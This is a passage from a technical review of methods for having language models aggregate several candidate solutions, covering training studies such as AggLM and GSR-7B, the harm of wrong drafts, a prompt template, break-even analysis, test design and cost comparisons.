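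Models with 14 billion parameters or more tended to have a larger gap, but skill at mathematics mattered little. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that solved 54.4% of AIME 2024 problems in single attempts did slightly worse by aggregating than by voting. Wang and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot reliably get small models to aggregate well. That conclusion is too strong for newer small models, since Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 gained a lot from aggregation without special training. But when all the candidates were wrong, that model did worse than it did without any, so there is still plenty for training to improve.

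### Rewarding a correct final answer

Zhao and colleagues used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They started with Qwen3-1.7B and about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers:

1. The original model writes 128 solutions to each problem, at a high sampling temperature so that they vary.
2. The researchers divide the solutions into 16 sets of eight.
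3. The model in training reads the problem and one set, and writes eight new solutions.
4. Each new solution earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not. Training then favours the solutions that scored above the average of the eight.

The reward does not depend on how the model used the candidates, so the model can get the same reward by selecting a candidate, repairing one or starting over. The model learns little from sets where all eight new solutions succeed or all eight fail, because none gets a higher reward than the others.

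The table compares the trained model, called AggLM, with the alternatives. All the candidates come from the original Qwen3-1.7B.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 50.9% | 35.7% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| Majority vote over eight | 67.9% | 45.9% | 29.0% | 26.7% |
| Aggregation, untrained | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Aggregation, trained (AggLM) | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
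| At least one of eight right | 76.5% | 61.4% | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Aggregation roughly matched voting before training and beat it by 3 to 5 points afterward. That gain closes between a quarter and just over half of the gap between voting and the best score perfect selection could achieve, shown in the last row. Each contest has 30 problems, so 4 points is little more than one problem. But AggLM also beat voting on all four contests when the candidates came from the larger Qwen3-8B, and when they came from Qwen3-1.7B with its reasoning turned off.

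AggLM's gains over voting were largest when the most common answer had few votes. When most candidates agreed, AggLM did about as well as voting. So it seems to have learned to override weak majorities without overriding many strong ones.

Training a model on 40,000 problems to use candidates may simply make it better at mathematics. To check this, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to solve the same problems directly, which raised its AIME 2025 score only from 35.7% to 37.2%. They also trained a single model both to solve problems directly and to use candidates. It scored 38.9% on AIME 2025 from the problem alone and 49.4% with eight candidates.

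This second result compares the same model with and without candidates. It shows that the candidates help on average, but not whether they help when all of them are wrong, which is the case where Farmanfarmaian found that they harmed an untrained model.

Zhao and colleagues give one example of a recovery from a set of candidates that were all wrong. The problem asks for the area of a region in the form a√b, and then for a + b. AggLM calculated an area of 507√3, which gives the correct answer, 510. It then compared this with the candidates' answers of 15, 28 and 508, and considered whether 508 might be right before settling on 510 without much confidence. The researchers present this as the model combining useful strategies from the candidates. The model also seems to have nearly given up a correct answer because no candidate agreed with it.

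Response length is another reason for doubt. On AIME 2025, AggLM wrote 3,157 tokens on average, compared with 2,852 before training and 10,612 when the original model solved problems from scratch. Training seems to have made the model better at judging candidates without making it do much more solving of its own, which it needs to do when every candidate is wrong.

### Mixing right and wrong majorities

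Zhao and colleagues call a set of candidates hard if its most common answer is wrong, and easy otherwise. They kept every hard set and varied the number of easy ones. With half as many easy sets as hard ones, for example, the most common answer is right in a third of the sets used for training.

| Easy sets, relative to hard ones | Training sets with a right majority | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
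|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 63.6% | 44.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| 0% | 0% | 64.2% | 46.1% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| 5% | 5% | 68.9% | 48.7% | 33.3% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 33% | 70.7% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| 270% (all of them) | 73% | 66.2% | 46.7% | 30.0% | 28.9% |

If training includes all the easy sets, following the majority earns the reward about three times out of four, so training does little to teach the model anything subtler. Many of these sets probably also provide no training signal, because all eight of the model's new solutions are right. If training includes only hard sets, the model rarely earns a reward, and never for following the majority.

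These explanations don't account for why so few easy sets are enough to fix the problem. At the 5% setting, rewards are still rare and distrusting the majority is still almost always correct, yet accuracy is 3 to 6 points higher than with no easy sets. The amount of training data is nearly the same, so it can't explain the gain either. In practice, the exact proportion matters little as long as the training data contains both easy and hard sets, since results were similar anywhere from 5% to 50%.

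The number of sets per problem mattered even less. AggLM scored 49.7% on AIME 2025 with two sets per problem and 50.0% with 16. A builder could therefore generate 16 solutions per problem instead of 128 with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Training one model for both jobs

Another approach is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Drafts to Answers*, used it to teach aggregation for everyday chat requests. Each training example contained a request, several drafts and a merged answer written by Qwen2.5-72B. After training on about 64,000 examples, Llama 3.1 8B reached a length-corrected win rate of 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, ahead of the far larger Llama 3.1 405B. The comparison model, trained without drafts, imitated the best responses already in the dataset instead of Qwen2.5-72B's answers, so part of the advantage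 over it may come from better examples.

Wang and colleagues built GSR-7B in a similar way for mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B wrote four candidates per problem, and a larger teacher model read them and wrote an improved solution for the smaller model to imitate. The researchers deliberately kept sets in which every candidate was wrong. They combined 184,000 refinement examples with 184,000 examples of solving a problem directly, and gave both kinds equal weight.

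| Average over five benchmarks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 35.9% | 64.3% |
| Majority vote over four | 39.4% | 70.5% |
| Aggregation of four | 39.4% | 73.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from better candidates, since single attempts gained 28 points. Aggregation's lead over voting grew from zero to 3.1 points. The lead is 2.5 points when the vote is over five attempts, which takes the same number of model calls as aggregation.

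To find out whether both kinds of example were necessary, Wang and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 examples each:

| Training examples | AIME 2024, single attempt | AIME 2024, aggregation | AIME 2025, single attempt | AIME 2025, aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 38.3% | 44.3% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Aggregation only | 26.4% | 45.0% | 23.5% | 30.0% |
| Half of each | 37.5% | 51.5% | 29.0% | 36.5% |

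The model trained on the mixture scored highest after aggregation and lost less than a point on single attempts. However, each model aggregated its own candidates, so the scores reflect both its skill at aggregating and the quality of its candidates. On AIME 2024, the model trained only on aggregation improved on its own single attempts by 18.6 points, compared with 14.0 for the mixed model. It may have been better at aggregating but had worse candidates. Giving all three models the same candidates would show which one aggregates best.

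The skill also carried over to logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, though the training data contained only mathematics. Aggregating candidates did 7.2% better than voting with GSR-7B, but 7.6% worse than voting with the untrained model.

The single attempts in the tables come from the same trained model, so comparing its results with and without candidates shows that candidates help it on average. That comparison is missing for sets in which every candidate is wrong, where the model could be making nearly all of its recoveries by solving the problem from scratch.

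*Reasoning over mathematical objects* identifies two faults in methods of this kind. The solver is trained without accounting for the aggregator that will read its solutions, so the solutions may be needlessly alike. The aggregator is usually trained on solutions from another model or an earlier version, which may differ from those it will read in use. The paper proposes ParaGator, which trains one model to do both jobs on solutions it generates during training. ParaGator rewards candidate generation by pass@k and aggregation by pass@1, because the user receives only one answer.

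The choice of reward for the candidates can change what the model learns. Suppose approach A works on 60% of problems, approach B works on the other 40%, and the model cannot tell in advance which one a problem needs. If it always uses A, a single attempt succeeds 60% of the time, and so does a group of four. If it picks at random for each attempt, a single attempt succeeds only 50% of the time, but a group of four contains a right solution 94% of the time. A reward for single attempts therefore pushes the model toward always using A, while a pass@4 reward pushes it toward varying its approach.

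Variety helps only if the aggregator can find the correct candidate. If the aggregator succeeded as often as GSR-7B did on AIME 2024 for each number of correct candidates, the final accuracy in this example would be about 80% with random choice and 62% with A alone. An aggregator that followed the majority would lose much of that advantage.

ParaGator outperformed existing parallel methods on competition mathematics and science questions. As with GSR, and for the same reason, this does not show that its aggregator extracts anything useful from wrong candidates. There is also evidence that training on candidates unlike those the model later sees does limited harm. Wang and colleagues trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter models on candidates from the 7-billion-parameter model, and the 14-billion-parameter model then scored 68.1% on AIME 2024 with its own candidates, compared with 56.7% for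 voting. The case for ParaGator may therefore depend more on the variety of its candidates than on keeping them up to date.

*SPIRAL* takes the idea further by rewarding only the final output of the whole process. A group of candidates that contains a correct solution earns nothing if the aggregator always overlooks it, whereas a pass@k reward would still give the group credit. Training therefore favors candidates that the aggregator can use. It is also harder, because standard reinforcement learning assigns a reward to one response, while this reward belongs to a whole set.

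### When ordinary training makes aggregation worse

Developers routinely use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning, with prompts that contain only the problem. Venkatraman and colleagues tested how this affects aggregation. They trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 300 steps on about 16,000 mathematics problems and 2,048 problems from each of six puzzle tasks. One version's prompts contained only the problem. The other version, which they call *aggregation-aware*, was also trained on prompts that contained a problem and four candidate solutions from the original model. The reward for both depended on whether the new solution was correct.

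Each version then went through ten rounds of recursive self-aggregation on two mathematics contests, a set of programming problems and two sets of puzzles. The version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did worse than the original model on four of the five tests. The aggregation-aware version beat the ordinary one on all five and the original model on all but AIME 2025. The aggregation-aware version also improved markedly at programming, although its training data contained no programming problems.

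Venkatraman and colleagues blame the mismatch between training and use, since a model trained only on bare problems is then given prompts full of candidates. Reinforcement learning might also make a model's solutions more alike, leaving fewer right answers to spread through the population. However, the aggregation-aware version's training also included bare problems, and it still improved on most tasks, which favours the mismatch explanation.

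These scores all measure the complete procedure, so they don't show how it performed when every candidate was wrong. A model that does better on single attempts may not be better at aggregating candidates, so adding prompts with candidates to the training data is a simple precaution for developers who plan to aggregate.

### Teaching a model to start again

GPT-OSS-20B often did badly even after correctly rejecting a draft, so Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce the harm from wrong drafts by teaching it to solve the problem as though those drafts weren't there.

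They built the training examples by joining pieces of the model's own reasoning:

- For a wrong draft, the example starts with a check by GPT-OSS-20B that correctly finds the draft wrong. A sentence then announces that the problem needs a new solution, and a correct solution follows that the model had written from the problem alone.
- For a right draft, the example starts with a check that correctly finds it right, followed by a fixed text that adopts its answer.

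The 80,000 examples were half of each kind, with drafts from five open models, so the lesson was not simply to ignore drafts. The table gives results on the medium-difficulty contest problems from the main experiment on contextual drag. (The untrained score with a wrong draft on HMMT 2025 differs slightly from the 20.5% given earlier because the source reports both.)

| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
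|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no draft | 51.9% | 51.9% | 40.2% | 58.6% |
| Untrained, one wrong draft | 17.5% | 18.8% | 13.3% | 21.2% |
| Trained, one wrong draft | 40.6% | 20.7% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Untrained, one right draft | 73.1% | 73.6% | 70.3% | 76.8% |
| Trained, one right draft | 50.6% | 49.0% | 44.9% | 49.1% |

When the draft was wrong, correct answers on AIME 2024 more than doubled, from 28 to 65 in 160 attempts. On AIME 2025, they rose only from 39 to 43 in 208 attempts. The AIME 2024 set contains only ten problems, so the gains of 2 to 7 percentage points on the other three contests are probably a better guide.

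The results for the two years differ partly because of how the model performed after rejecting the wrong draft. On AIME 2024 it scored 52.9%, as good as the untrained model with no draft, but on AIME 2025 it scored 38.7%, lower than before training. The rejected draft stays in the prompt, so it can still influence the new solution. The model also has to notice that the draft is wrong. Every check in the training data reached the right verdict, but some checks in real use are wrong. The training examples with correct drafts taught the model to copy the answer of any draft it accepts, so when it accepts a wrong draft, it copies the wrong answer.

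When given a correct draft, the trained model lost 22 to 28 points. Its scores are close to those of the untrained model with no draft, so it may be rejecting many correct drafts and solving the problems again. Cheng and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that long checks may leave less room for solving.

The experiment did not test the trained model without a draft; all no-draft comparisons use the untrained model. If fine-tuning made GPT-OSS-20B worse at mathematics in general, its scores would fall with both right and wrong drafts, and some of the apparent distrust of right drafts would come from that general decline.

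Cheng and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the same problems, rewarding only the final answer. In tests with a wrong draft, this training improved results by only 1.9 to 5.0 points. They conclude that such a reward does not teach a model to start again. This seems to conflict with AggLM's success, but they do not say whether the training prompts contained drafts. If the prompts contained only problems, the results of Venkatraman and colleagues would lead us to expect little benefit.

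### The cost of distrust

The central difficulty is that a model has to resist wrong candidates and rely on right ones, and training that strengthens one habit can weaken the other. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the candidates are wrong. If training gains g points when the draft is wrong and loses l points when it is right, it raises overall accuracy only if the share of wrong drafts is greater than

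l / (g + l)

| Contest | Gain with a wrong draft | Loss with a right draft | Share of drafts that must be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.1 | 22.5 | 49% |
| AIME 2025 | 1.9 | 24.5 | 93% |
| HMMT 2024 | 5.9 | 25.4 | 81% |
| HMMT 2025 | 6.6 | 27.7 | 81% |

GPT-OSS-20B's own attempts at these problems are wrong between 41% and 60% of the time. If the drafts it received were wrong equally often, the trained model would average about 38% accuracy over the four contests and the untrained one about 46%. Solving each problem without a draft gives 51%. The 38% and 46% are rough estimates because the drafts in the experiment came from other models, but the fallback training would clearly hurt accuracy here. It makes sense only where nearly all drafts are wrong, and a builder who knows they are can leave the drafts out instead.

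The trade-off may be less severe with several candidates. With a single draft, the model has nothing to compare and must rely entirely on its own check. With several, disagreement points to a step worth checking, and agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. AggLM's results fit this, since it gained most when the candidates were divided and roughly matched voting when a large majority agreed. Its training also rewarded the result without prescribing a procedure, so the model was free to trust some candidates and reject others. For problems whose answers a program can check, the best-supported choice is therefore reinforcement learning on a mix of sets where the majority is right and sets where it is wrong, though nobody has shown that this removes the harm when every candidate is wrong.

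## Putting a prompt together and testing it

A builder who can't train a model can still choose which attempts to include in the prompt, what the prompt asks for, and when to skip it. The procedure below is for problems with a single checkable answer. It draws on the evidence so far, but nobody has tested it as a whole, so its settings are starting points.

### From four attempts to one answer

1. Have the strongest available model solve the problem four times from the problem alone.
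2. Take the last answer in each attempt and group equivalent answers, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count together.
3. Discard any attempt that fails a reliable check, such as an AIME answer above 999.
4. If at least three attempts agree, return their answer.
5. Otherwise, keep one write-up for each distinct answer, remove any hidden thinking, shuffle the write-ups and put them in the template below.
6. If only one attempt survives step 3, or none does, solve the problem afresh.
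7. Return the last answer in the new solution.

A program can group answers that are numbers or formulas. For answers in words, *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) uses a model prompted to group equivalent answers, count each group and return the largest.

In the divisor problem, the answers are 82, 22, 103 and 82. No three agree, so three write-ups go into the template. The procedure does not catch an error that three attempts share.

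### The template

```
Solve this problem.

{problem}

Here are {n} earlier solutions, in random order. Their final answers
all differ, so at most one is right, and possibly none is.

Solution A
{working, ending with its final answer}

Solution B
{working, ending with its final answer}

Find where the solutions first disagree, and settle that point from
the problem itself.
Reuse any step you have confirmed, even from a solution whose final
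answer is wrong.
If no solution can be repaired, solve the problem from the beginning.
Write out a complete solution. Do not just name the best one.
Put the final answer in \boxed{} on the last line, and use \boxed{}
nowhere else.
```

| Part of the template | Reason |
|---|---|
| The problem comes first | The model reads the question before it sees anyone's answer |
| "in random order" | The model has no reason to treat the first solution as the best |
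| "at most one is right" | This is true by construction, because step 5 keeps one write-up per answer |
| Working, then the answer | A partly right solution is useful only if its steps are visible |
| "Find where the solutions first disagree" | A conflict between two solutions shows the model where to look for an error |
| "Reuse any step you have confirmed" | Recombination depends on keeping good steps from wrong solutions |
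| "solve the problem from the beginning" | This permits a fresh solve without demanding a new method, since the old method may contain only a slip |
| "Write out a complete solution" | Models did slightly better when they wrote a solution than when they picked one by number |
| One box, on the last line | The scoring program can't mistake a quoted answer for the final one |

The line about disagreement is the first one to try deleting, because requests to check earlier work helped some models and hurt others.

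When there is only one earlier attempt, more evidence supports the neutral prompt from Wu and colleagues, which asks the model to solve the problem independently.

### Break-even points between the methods

The accuracies that Farmanfarmaian measured give a rough idea of when each method is best. Suppose that a share w of the sets are all wrong and that every other set has at least two right candidates. The expected accuracies, in percent, are:

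- aggregation: 15.5w + 88.7(1 − w)
- fresh solve: 27.7w + 59.7(1 − w)
- majority vote: 96.0(1 − w)

The best method depends on w, the share of sets that are all wrong. Voting is best when w is below about 32%. Above that, aggregation does better because voting scores nothing on all-wrong sets. Aggregation scores 29 points higher than a fresh solve on the good sets but 12 points lower on the all-wrong ones, so a fresh solve is best once w exceeds about 70%.

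On sets with exactly one correct candidate, aggregation scores 67.2%, compared with 43.0% for a fresh solve and 15.6% for voting. The table shows some illustrative mixes. Wang and colleagues recorded the third for GSR-7B on AIME 2024.

| None right / one right / two or more right | Aggregation | Fresh solve | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 0% / 80% | 74.1% | 53.3% | 76.8% |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 69.8% | 50.0% | 60.7% |
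| 28% / 13% / 58% | 65.1% | 48.4% | 58.1% |
| 75% / 15% / 10% | 30.6% | 33.2% | 11.9% |

If at least about an eighth of the sets have exactly one correct candidate, aggregation beats voting no matter how the remaining sets divide. GSR-7B scored 66.0% with aggregation and 60.0% with voting in the third mix, so the estimate is close even for a different model.

These figures come from one small model, and some of the differences behind them could be due to chance. The sets with more than one correct candidate had two, three or four about equally often, which may not be true of real workloads.

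In use, the builder doesn't know the mix or which kind of set a given problem has produced. If the kind of set were known for each problem in the third mix, choosing accordingly between solving from scratch, aggregating and voting would score 72.8%, almost 8 points more than always aggregating.

### Using agreement to choose a method

The builder can count how many candidates agree, even without knowing how many are right. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this agreement to choose a method. The system solves a problem twice and returns the answer if both attempts agree. If they disagree, it makes two more attempts and returns their answer if those two agree. If the new attempts also disagree, the model rewrites the problem in simpler words and solves the new version once.

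To test the choice, they sorted problems by where agreement appeared and ran each method on every group with new samples from Qwen3-8B.

| Benchmark | Where agreement appeared | Share of problems | One attempt | Vote over six | Rewrite and solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | First pair | 66.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 93.4% |
| MATH-500 | Second pair | 10.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 66.5% |
| MATH-500 | Neither pair | 23.6% | 33.3% | 39.7% | 68.3% |
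| OlympiadBench | First pair | 55.3% | 63.4% | 65.4% | 61.1% |
| OlympiadBench | Second pair | 8.7% | 11.1% | 44.8% | 38.1% |
| OlympiadBench | Neither pair | 36.0% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 27.8% |

Agreement clearly separates easy problems from hard ones. When there was no agreement, another ordinary attempt or a larger vote helped little, but rewriting helped a great deal. In a separate comparison, the system averaged 79.3%, compared with 72.6% when the same number of problems was randomly assigned to each method.

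However, the size of the gain from rewriting is doubtful. Weighted by the shares in the table, the one-attempt figures for OlympiadBench average 37.5%, but the figure in the main results is 46.4%. The 8,000-token output limit may also have caused some of the disagreement between attempts by cutting them off before they reached an answer. With twice the limit, the system's lead over the next-best method fell from 6.9 points to 4.2. Lin and colleagues did not test aggregation on the problems without agreement, so a builder would have to compare it with rewriting as an alternative for step 5.

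Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found agreement much less useful there. The method drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least 75% of them agreed on it, and otherwise voted over 64. It scored 36.8% with Qwen and 31.2% with Llama, while always voting over 64 scored 36.9% and 31.3%, so it saved samples without improving accuracy. Among the questions with the most agreement, Qwen's leading answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%.

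The gate could hardly have improved accuracy, because an answer that gets 75% of eight votes will usually also win among 64. The poor accuracy of high-agreement answers matters more, because step 4 would accept them. On multiple-choice questions with a weak model, that step will probably return many wrong answers that most candidates share.

The safest course is to calibrate the rule on problems with known answers. Four attempts can produce five patterns: all the same, three against one, two against two, one pair with two different answers, or all different. Measuring each method within each pattern lets the rule depend on the pattern, which the system can observe, instead of the unknown mix. A fourth option is to send problems with little agreement to a stronger model. In *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026), sending 30% of MATH-500 problems from Phi-3.5-mini to GPT-4o-mini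 in this way raised accuracy from 46.7% to 61.3%, although sending any 30% would have helped somewhat.

Another visible signal during repeated refinement is a revision identical to its input. In *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a model revises its solutions without random sampling, so once a revision changes nothing, later ones won't either, even if the solution is wrong. The system then stops revising and samples a new solution. On MATH-500, the first revision left 35% of the initial solutions unchanged. Switching to new samples raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.6%, which only matched a majority vote using the same amount of computation.

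### Changes for code and open-ended writing

For code, tests can replace most of the voting. The system runs every candidate and returns one that passes. If several pass, it can group them by behaviour instead of text. Lin and colleagues count two programs as agreeing if they produce the same output on every example input in the problem statement. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) selects programs for visual puzzles by running them on each puzzle's solved examples.

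If every program fails, fresh attempts are the better default for small models. To show failed programs to a stronger model, a builder should replace the template's sentence about differing answers with each program's failing input, expected output and actual output, and end the prompt with a request for one complete program. The final score should come from tests that the system never used for selection or retries. Otherwise, programs that merely fit the visible tests will count as correct.

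Open-ended writing has no answers to group and often no single right one, so steps 2 to 4 and the line "at most one is right" no longer apply. *Universal Self-Consistency*, which the same work on puzzles describes, replaces the vote with a model's judgment of which response is most consistent with the others. That may suit factual summaries, but it rewards what is common, which in an essay may be the least interesting part. For a report or a letter, the second half of the template could read:

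```
Write one new version that meets the request above.
Keep the points that answer the request best, whichever draft they
come from.
Where drafts contradict each other, keep only what the source material
supports.
Use one consistent structure and tone, and stay under {limit} words.
```

Readers, or a model acting as judge, should compare the merged version with a fresh draft and the best original draft, without knowing which is which. All versions need the same length limit, because judges may prefer a longer text for its length alone.

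### The test

A builder can test the template with problems from the intended use whose answers are known:

1. Sample the candidates exactly as the finished system will, and use the answer key only for scoring. The results will then also reveal the mix of right and wrong candidates.
2. For each set, run the candidate prompt and a fresh solve with the same model, sampling settings and output limit. Also record the majority vote. Unanimous sets can skip the candidate prompt, since the template needs at least two different answers.
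3. Score the last answer in each response.
4. Report accuracy separately for sets with none, one, and two or more right candidates.
5. Among the wrong responses, count how many repeat a wrong answer from the prompt. Make the same count for the fresh solves, which never saw those answers.
6. Save the full text of every prompt and response.

To find the last answer, Farmanfarmaian's revised program looks for the last boxed answer, then for an answer tag, then for the words "final answer", and finally at the last line. On all-wrong sets, this rule and the original first-answer rule extracted different answers from 13.2% of the aggregated responses and 37.7% of the fresh solves, so the choice of rule matters for the control too.

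In step 5, only the amount by which the candidate prompt's matching rate exceeds that of the fresh solves is evidence of copying.

Saving the full text can expose mistakes in the test. In one of Farmanfarmaian's timing runs, the program left out the system message and the formatting that marks where the user's message begins and ends, and the median response grew from 1,366 tokens to the 16,384-token limit. Althoubi recommends reporting, for each benchmark, the token limit, the share of responses that hit it and the share with a usable answer. Fresh solves need the most careful monitoring because 8.7% of them reached the limit in Farmanfarmaian's rerun, compared with 0.6% of aggregated responses.

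Several sets from one problem are not independent evidence, because a problem that happens to suit the candidate prompt may do so in every set. The builder should therefore average each method's results within each problem and apply the same sign test that Farmanfarmaian used. If the methods differ on 20 problems, one must win at least 15 for p to fall below 0.05. Equally good methods would split 15 to 5 or wider 4.1% of the time, and 14 to 6 or wider 11.5% of the time.

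Twenty differing problems are too few to detect a moderate advantage. If one method were truly better on 70% of such problems, it would reach the 15 wins needed for significance only about 42% of the time. With 60 differing problems, the chance of a significant result rises above 80%. In Farmanfarmaian's data, the methods differed on about 20 of the 55 problems whose candidate solutions were all wrong, so finding 60 differing problems would take roughly 165 such problems. The builder should also choose the wording on one group of problems and run the final test on another, because the best of several prompts will look better than it is on the problems used to choose it.

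### Counting the cost

An equal output limit does not mean an equal cost. These are Farmanfarmaian's averages for all-wrong sets, with median times from a smaller sample on one A100 processor:

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation of four candidates | 18,722 | 1,737 | 13.9 s |
| Fresh solve | 218 | 8,310 | 55.8 s |

Aggregation processed more than twice as many tokens but took a quarter of the time, because a model reads a prompt in parallel and writes one token after another. Which method costs less money depends on the price ratio. If a written token costs r times as much as a token read, the two cost the same when

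18,722 + 1,737r = 218 + 8,310r

which gives r ≈ 2.8. Above that ratio, aggregation is cheaper.

This counts only the extra call. If the four candidates don't exist yet, both aggregation and voting also require generating them, but a single fresh solve does not. Suppose that each candidate takes 5,000 written tokens and that r is 4. The aggregation call is then equivalent to about 6,400 written tokens, which is more than the 5,000 needed for a fifth attempt. A fair comparison would therefore be between aggregating four candidates and voting over at least five.

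The builder should also decide whether time or total computation matters more. Bilal and colleagues count all processing as computation, including prompts and discarded work. With the same amount of computation, their system and majority voting were equally accurate on a sample of MATH-500 questions, but their system took a median of 78.5 seconds and voting took 176.5. When they gave both methods the same limit on sequential steps, which largely determines waiting time, voting matched their system's accuracy with less than half the computation.

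### What to change first

The split results and the matching count usually narrow down what has gone wrong. It is best to change one thing at a time, or the next test won't show which change helped.

| Test result | Likely cause | First change to try |
|---|---|---|
| On all-wrong sets, the prompt does worse than a fresh solve, and wrong responses match displayed answers far more often | The model adopts answers from the prompt | Filter each candidate down to its useful steps before showing it |
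| On all-wrong sets, the prompt does worse, responses are short, and matching is near the fresh-solve rate | The model patches the candidates instead of solving, or the prompt is too long | Show two candidates instead of four |
| With one right candidate, the model often adopts a wrong one | The model can't tell which argument holds | Use a stronger model for the aggregation call |
| With two or more right, the prompt does worse than voting | The model overturns correct majorities | Also accept an answer with two votes when the other two differ |
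| The prompt beats a fresh solve but not a vote of equal cost | The model mostly selects answers that voting would also find | Drop the prompt and vote over more samples |
| Accuracy and response length match a fresh solve in every group | The model ignores the candidates | Delete the line that permits starting from the beginning |
| Most sets without a majority are all wrong | The problems are too hard for the model that writes the candidates | Send those problems to a stronger model, without the candidates |
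| Many fresh solves hit the output limit | The control has too little room | Raise the limit for both methods and rerun |
| The winner changes between first-answer and last-answer scoring | Responses quote other answers before giving their own | Score only the last box, and read the responses on which the two rules disagree |
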